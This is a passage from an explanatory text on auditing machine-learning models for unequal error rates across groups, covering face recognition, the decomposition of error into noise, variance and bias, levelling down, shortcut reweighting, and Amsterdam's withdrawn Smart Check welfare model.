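The 58 percent probably overstates how much of the gap lighting explains, because the researchers chose which patterns to keep after checking which ones had the smallest gaps in the same photographs. The third method, which matches lighting most completely, removed only about a third of the gap. Lighting evidently contributes, but most of the gap on these photographs has another source or depends on aspects of lighting that the researchers did not measure.

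Hair seems to explain more of the gap between women and men. Face recognition programs generally make more false matches and miss more true matches among women than among men. Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* that a bearded man and a clean-shaven man look less alike than two clean-shaven men do, so beards reduce false matches among men. Women's hair also covers more of the face on average, which makes it harder to match two photographs of the same woman.

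Researchers removed images of bald people and people with facial hair, and balanced the remaining images of women and men for how much hair covered the face. The gap in error between women and men then "largely disappears", for both Black and white people and with two face recognition programs. One of those programs was trained on equal numbers of women and men and still had the gap before the adjustment, so a shortage of women in the training data does not explain it.

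But the comparison also left out most of the men, because the researchers' software found facial hair in 70 percent of white men's images and 90 percent of Black men's in the main dataset. The software recognised only 32 of 100 clean-shaven Black men as clean-shaven, compared with 81 of 100 clean-shaven white men. The result shows that the programs do about as well on women as on men with similar hair. Outside the test, though, many men have beards and few women do, so women still face a higher risk of a false match.

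### When adjustment hides the harm

A case may be hard only for a particular model, but adjusting for difficulty treats the difficulty as inherent to the case. In the example at the start of this section, hard cases have an error rate of 25 percent in both groups, so the adjusted gap is zero. Suppose these cases are hard only because the developer collected few examples of them, and a model trained on more would have an error rate of 10 percent.

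| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with the current model | 90 | 170 |
| Errors with the better model | 60 | 80 |
| Avoidable errors | 30 | 90 |
| Gap after adjusting for difficulty, either model | none | none |

B has three times as many avoidable errors as A. The adjusted comparison gives the same result for both models, so an auditor relying on it would clear a developer who had neglected the cases that mostly come from B.

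Pfohl and colleagues concede that, under covariate shift, an arbitrarily poor model that ignores group passes the comparison as easily as the best possible one. For example, a model that calls everyone healthy makes the same errors on any two groups of people with the same features and the same risk. Holding the score constant has a similar weakness, since a poor model can satisfy sufficiency, as the lender's did when it scored everyone by postcode. Pfohl and colleagues leave it to future work to separate the errors that no model could avoid from those caused by a poor fit.

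The problem is worst when hard cases come from only one group. If all 600 hard cases belonged to B, the hard cases in the reweighted population would also all be B's. B's hard cases would then be compared with themselves, and the difference would be zero whatever the model's error rate on them.

One way an auditor can look for avoidable difficulty is to ask people to do the same task. In Koenecke and colleagues' study, human transcribers marked part of the speech as unintelligible in 16 percent of the Black speakers' clips and 11 percent of the white speakers'. This suggests that the Black speakers' recordings were somewhat harder to understand, but removing those clips hardly changed the results. People could understand most of what the systems got wrong, so the recordings contained the information needed to transcribe it.

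Another approach is to train the model further on the difficult cases and see whether the errors fall. Ezema and colleagues trained Whisper on about 8,000 more utterances from tutors of each race. On a separate matched set, the word error rate fell from 44 to 35 percent for Black tutors and from 32 to 28 percent for white tutors, so some of the original errors were avoidable for both groups. The improvement looks larger for Black tutors, but on the researchers' main measure the difference in improvement was not statistically significant. If further training had not helped, that would have been weaker evidence that the errors were unavoidable, since the new examples might have been too few or of the wrong kind.

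### What not to adjust for

Whether to adjust for something depends on whether it belongs to the test or to the way people will use the model. People no longer dictate messages onto cassettes, so an auditor should remove the effect of cassette tape before drawing conclusions about dictation. The auditor should not remove the effect of dialect, because people who speak a dialect will use it when they talk to their phones, and a system that can't understand it serves them badly. Adjusting for the number of dialect features would probably shrink the gap in speech recognition considerably, since error rises with them, but it would hide this problem. The same applies to skin colour and hairstyle in face recognition.

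Whether to adjust for lighting depends on the case. If a police force always uses the same camera settings and they suit one skin tone better than another, the camera is part of the system that treats people unequally. Adjusting for brightness then helps to find the cause, but not to decide whether there is a problem. Wu and colleagues recommend setting the lighting for each person, but an audit that had already adjusted the difference away would provide no grounds for doing so.

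An auditor should also avoid adjusting for anything that happens after the model's prediction. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 100 of 1,000 recordings wrong in each of two groups. Users in group J correct 50 of those errors and users in group K correct 10. If the auditor compares only recordings that nobody corrected, the error rate is 50/950, or about 5 percent, in J and 90/990, or about 9 percent, in K. The adjustment creates this gap, since the recogniser's error rate is 10 percent in both groups. Adjusting for a difficulty rating based on the model's own mistakes can instead hide a real gap, because cases with the same rating will have similar error rates by construction.

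Variables that mean different things in different groups are also unsuitable. In the health program that predicted costs, for example, Black and white patients with equal medical costs were not equally sick. The number of past arrests can have the same problem.

Finally, adjusting for features that almost identify the group leaves almost nobody to compare. Pfohl and colleagues found that the features then appear to explain any gap, whatever its cause. This is a serious limitation for chest X-rays, which reveal so much about a patient's group. An auditor can check for this problem by estimating each person's probability of group membership from the features. If nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the adjusted result means very little. The auditor can restrict the comparison to people whose features are common in both groups, but the result then applies only to them.

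Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting the adjusted comparison alongside the ordinary one, and using knowledge of how the data arose to choose the variables to adjust for. It also helps to choose them before seeing the results, because an auditor with a long enough list of variables can often find a combination that makes a gap disappear.

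## Deciding what to change once a gap is confirmed

A model may still make more errors on one group after an auditor has corrected the labels, ruled out chance and compared similar people. The developer then has to choose a remedy based on where the errors come from. More training data reduced Whisper's errors on Black tutors, but it would not have helped the health program that predicted costs instead of illness.

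### Noise, variance and bias

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's error into three parts, each with its own remedy.

| Part | Where the error comes from | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The features don't determine the outcome, so even the best possible predictor is sometimes wrong | Better features |
| Variance | The model depends on which records the developer happened to train it on | More data from the group |
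| Bias | This type of model can't represent the pattern in the group, even with plenty of data | A more suitable model |

The gap in prediction error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, variance and bias. "Bias" here is a statistical term and does not mean prejudice.

Suppose 20 percent of patients with identical records are ill. The best prediction is that all of them are healthy, and its 20 percent error rate is the noise. A developer trains ten models, each on a different sample. Nine predict that these patients are healthy and one predicts that they are ill, so the average error is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80, or 26 percent.

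The average error is 26 percent, which is less than the sum of the noise (20 percent) and the variance (10 percent, the share of models that disagree with the majority), because the one model that disagrees is right about the patients who are ill. The formula corrects for this by multiplying the noise by the share of models that make the best prediction minus the share that don't. Here that is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the error is 16 + 10 = 26 percent. If nine of the ten models had called these patients ill, the average error would have been 74 percent, mostly from bias.

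Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a developer can close the gap only by getting new information or by adding avoidable errors. In the court example, the gap came entirely from noise, because nothing in the records showed which frequent thieves would reoffend.

### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve shows how a group's error falls as the training data grow. To draw one, the auditor trains the model on random subsets of different sizes, tests each version on the same held-out people, and averages over many repetitions. Chen and colleagues fit this curve to each group:

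error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training records from the group, and α and β describe how fast the error falls. The first term is the variance, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The limit δ is the noise and bias that remain however much data the developer collects.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 records from group J and 1,600 from group K.

| Training records from the group | Error in J | Error in K |
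|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 36% |
| 400 | 15% | 26% |
| 1,600 | 12.5% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 18% (estimate) |
| Unlimited | 10% (estimate) | 16% (estimate) |

With four times as much data, K's error fell by 10 points and then by 5. If the drops keep halving, they will total another 5 points, and K's error will approach 16 percent.

The current error is 21 percent for K and 11 percent for J, a gap of 10 points. K is 5 points above its limit and J is 1 point above, so variance accounts for 4 points of the gap. Collecting 8,400 more records from K would remove 3 of those 4 points. The other 6 points of the gap are noise or bias. The developer can't separate these using the curve, but can try a more flexible model. If that model lowers K's limit from 16 percent to 12 and leaves J's at 10, bias accounted for at least 4 of the 6 points. The last 2 may be noise, or bias that both models share.

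The estimated limits are sensitive to small changes in measured error. If K's measured error at 1,600 records were 22 percent instead of 21, the same calculation would put its limit above 19 percent. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that it is usually impossible to measure noise or bias directly, because the best possible predictor is unknown. The curve also assumes that only a group's own records reduce its error. *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (2025) notes that it remains unclear how to model the benefit one group gets from another group's data.

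### The 2018 experiments

Chen and colleagues first applied the method to 32,561 US census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 45 percent of the high-earning women and 39 percent of the high-earning men, but its false positive rate was 3 percent for women and 11 percent for men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced the gap in misses by 40 percent. They estimated that with unlimited data of the same kind, the gap in misses would fall to about 4 points, but the gap in false positives would stay at about 8.

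Chen and colleagues also looked for places where better features might help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41 percent of high-earning women and 16 percent of high-earning men, a much larger gap than in other jobs. They suggest that the recorded features explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories might help.

In a second experiment, they predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic and Black patients had very different error rates, though their death rates were similar, at about 10 and 11 percent. White patients, by far the largest group, did not have the lowest error, so group size alone did not explain the gaps. In a third experiment, on book reviews, they estimated that collecting more reviews of books by writers of the less represented gender might eliminate the gap.

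### Newer methods

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents another way to divide up a gap, for a model whose performance drops in a new setting, such as another hospital. The method splits the drop into a part due to differences in the features and a part due to differences in how the features relate to the outcome, then looks for the subgroups and variables responsible. When comparing two groups instead of two settings, an auditor removes the first part by adjusting for the mix of easy and hard cases.

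*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) estimates unfairness in the process that generated the data rather than in one trained model. This helps show whether a gap would persist with more data or arose because the developer fitted the model to a small sample. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) links measures such as true and false positive rates to Shapley values, which divide a result among its contributors. These methods help locate a gap, but the developer still has to test whether a proposed remedy works.

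### When more data or features don't help

Predictions from learning curves depend on new records resembling the old ones. But a hospital that needs more patients from a small group often has to get them from other hospitals. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested the effect of adding outside data, using intensive care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 records from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". Each test used only 400 patients, so chance may explain some of the changes in small groups.

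Choosing the hospital with the most patients from the target group, or the one with the most similar patients, did not reliably help. The difference between the share of a group's patients whom the model flagged and the share who had the outcome was a better guide. If 10 percent of a group have the outcome and the model flags 25 percent, at least 15 percent of its predictions for that group must be wrong, so part of this measure's link with accuracy is simple arithmetic. Tan and colleagues got the best results by combining new data with recalibration, which adjusts the scores to match the observed outcomes.

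*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) suggests that the effect of adding data from a group depends on how easily the groups can be told apart from the model's internal features. This may explain why more data is crucial in some cases and makes no difference in others. A developer can check how separable the groups are before paying for data.

A new feature can widen a gap even when it reduces error in both groups. Suppose a model has an error rate of 20 percent in both groups, and a laboratory test would halve it for patients who have had the test. If doctors have ordered the test for 90 percent of group J and 30 percent of group K, the error rate falls to 11 percent in J and 17 percent in K. Removing the test would close this six-point gap but make both groups worse off, so it would be better to test more people in K.

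A developer can also train a separate model for each group. This reduces bias if the groups need different rules, but it leaves each model with less data. In early tests by Chen and colleagues, separate models increased the error in both groups.

Sometimes the developer can train the same kind of model again. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports that retrained models often have similar accuracy but very different gaps in how often they select each group. The developer can keep retraining until another attempt is unlikely to reduce the gap much. The smallest gap found is probably partly due to luck, so the developer needs to measure that model's gap again on new test data.

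### Levelling down

A gap can also close because the model's predictions get worse for the better-served group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down and uses lung cancer screening as an example.

| | White patients detected | Black patients detected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 60 | 20 points |
| Flag more borderline Black patients | 80 | 70 | 10 points |
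| Also flag fewer borderline white patients | 70 | 70 | none |

The first change finds ten more cancers but also causes more false alarms. The second misses ten more cancers and helps nobody, yet an auditor who reported only the gap would record it as an improvement.

Methods that equalise rates while keeping accuracy high tend to produce this result because changing borderline predictions reduces accuracy the least. Flagging a patient with a 45 percent risk raises the expected number of errors by only 0.1, compared with 0.8 for a patient with a 10 percent risk. Changing borderline cases in both groups therefore loses less accuracy than bringing the worse-served group all the way up. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that both narrowed gaps partly by lowering rates for the better-served group.

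They propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead. If the minimum is 70 percent detection, the developer stops after the first change. With a higher minimum, the model would find more cancers in Black patients but send more healthy people for scans, so someone still has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable. Their objection also doesn't apply when one group's loss makes another's gain possible, as when a clinic has a fixed number of scans and gives some of them to patients it used to overlook.

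Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured how separate thresholds affected accuracy on US census data. Thresholds chosen to equalise error rates narrowed the gap between combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points but reduced accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and in the worst-served combination. The method aimed for balanced accuracy, which gives both outcome classes equal weight, and this fell by less: 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points in the worst-served combination.

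### Acting on the wrong groups

Developers usually try to help the group with the visible gap, but this may not work if the gap is caused by something else that is more common in one group. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones et al., 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Rebalancing the training data by sex did not help. Researchers later found that the model was using chest drains and heart-monitor wires as signs of disease, and that these were not equally common in men and women. When they balanced the test images for these devices, the gap disappeared.

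Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, celebrity photographs and online comments. In the X-rays, for instance, the label was fluid around the lungs, the shortcut was a pacemaker, and the groups were men and women. The shortcut gave the right answer for 95 percent of training examples in one group and 80 percent in the other, but it was useless for predicting the label in the test data.

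They then trained models with extra weight on different sets of examples. The table gives averages over the four datasets and two ways of reweighting.

| Sets used for reweighting | Accuracy in the worse-served group | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Group | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Group and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
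| Group, shortcut and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random sets | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Reweighting by group fails because the model can rely on the shortcut as before. If a developer doubles the weight of everyone in the second group, the shortcut still works for 80 percent of them. Reweighting by the combination of shortcut and label gives more weight to the exceptions, such as patients with a pacemaker and no fluid, so the model has to learn what fluid looks like.

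Using the groups with the visible gap reduced overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments across four methods and four datasets. The effect on the gap is less clear, since the rise from 6.4 to 7.2 points is well within the variation between training runs. Most of the original gap also came from the digits. The benefit of using the shortcut is much larger, but the researchers had planted the shortcut and knew what it was. They did not test other causes, such as too little data from one group, where acting on that group may be the right choice.

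Before retraining, a developer who suspects a shortcut can balance the test data for it, as in the chest drain case. If the gap remains, the developer should look for another cause.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried one of these remedies on Smart Check, a model that it then used on real people. The city built it to decide which welfare applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit applicants at home. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation with MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw, reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age.

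Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, published these figures for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers did the opposite, wrongly flagging more women and Dutch nationals.

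The figures imply that about 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants were labeled "investigation worthy". A single threshold would produce much the same pattern if that difference in risk were real. But the labels came from city staff and were, as the city admitted, partly subjective, so the difference may also reflect whom caseworkers suspected.

The city chose to equalise the second row, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. This spreads wrongful investigations evenly across groups, but people who have done nothing wrong can still be more likely to be investigated in one group than in another. If the wrongly flagged share of non-Dutch applicants fell to 13.7 percent, the false positive rate would still be 34 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 percent for Dutch ones, because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants had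 a clean label.

To close the gap, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. Suppose 600 of 1,000 non-Western applicants and 400 of 1,000 Western applicants have the label. The usual formula gives each labelled non-Western applicant a weight of 500/600, or 0.83, and each unlabelled one a weight of 500/400, or 1.25. It does the reverse for Western applicants. After weighting, half of each group has the label, so the model is less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as signs of risk. This corrects the records if caseworkers had been too suspicious of non-Western applicants, but distorts them if they hadn't.

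After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in precision grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than intended. Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold was too low, because more than half of the training records had the label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the population. But a low threshold doesn't readily explain why the gaps reversed.

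Chance might explain some of it. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six. On openresearch.amsterdam, the city calls the bias analysis inconclusive and reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives. The journalists, however, found more investigations and hardly any improvement in detecting problem applications.

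In November 2023, the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. It had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register (a public list of government algorithms), marks the model as out of use. The entry still describes the model as treating groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics, which was the finding before the pilot.

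Withdrawing the model did not end unequal treatment, because the city went back to caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". But the city had little evidence that the model was fairer or more effective, so its case for continuing was weak.

A council of benefit recipients and their representatives had argued that profiling every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Equalizing error rates would not have addressed that objection. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

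### What an audit report should state

Lighthouse Reports could check the model only because the city cooperated. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes, the journalists sent code for officials to run and got back totals for each group. Even then, the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. Most readers of an audit have only the report, which should therefore state:

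| What to state | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The error rate, its denominator and the threshold | Amsterdam's chosen measure could be equal while innocent applicants faced unequal risks |
| Who made the labels, and whose outcomes are unknown | The model may have learned the labellers' mistakes |
| How the auditor learned people's groups, and how many are unknown | Guesses and missing records can change the gap |
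| The number of people behind each rate, an interval for each gap, and how many groups the auditor tested | A small pilot can produce a gap by chance |
| What the auditor held constant, and why | An adjustment can remove the harm along with the confounder |
| Each group's rates before and after any change, including combined groups | A smaller gap may mean that everyone is worse off |
| Every remedy the developer tried, and the rule for choosing one | The best of many attempts looks better than it is |
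| How the existing process treats the same groups | Withdrawing the model means returning to that process |

Tomar adds that a report should show how much its results vary when the auditor repeats the audit. Hiding some people's race or sex from the training process changed the recommended remedy in 37 percent of comparisons, but repeating the audit with complete records and a different random seed changed it in 54 percent. The 37 percent figure is therefore no evidence that missing records made the audit unreliable, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the repeats also drew different samples of people.

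Existing rules cover only part of this list. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish comparisons of how often the tool selects people by sex, race and their combinations, along with the number of people whose group is unknown. The comparisons don't cover how often the tool is wrong about people in each group. The rules also let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

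If the report gives a verdict, it should also justify the cut-off. US auditors often treat a group's selection rate as acceptable if it is at least 0.8 times that of the most selected group. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) points out that this figure comes from legal tradition, and that there is no evidence that it identifies unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9 would. A tool with a ratio of 0.85 would pass at 0.7 and 0.8 but fail at 0.9, so the reader needs the ratio as well as the verdict.
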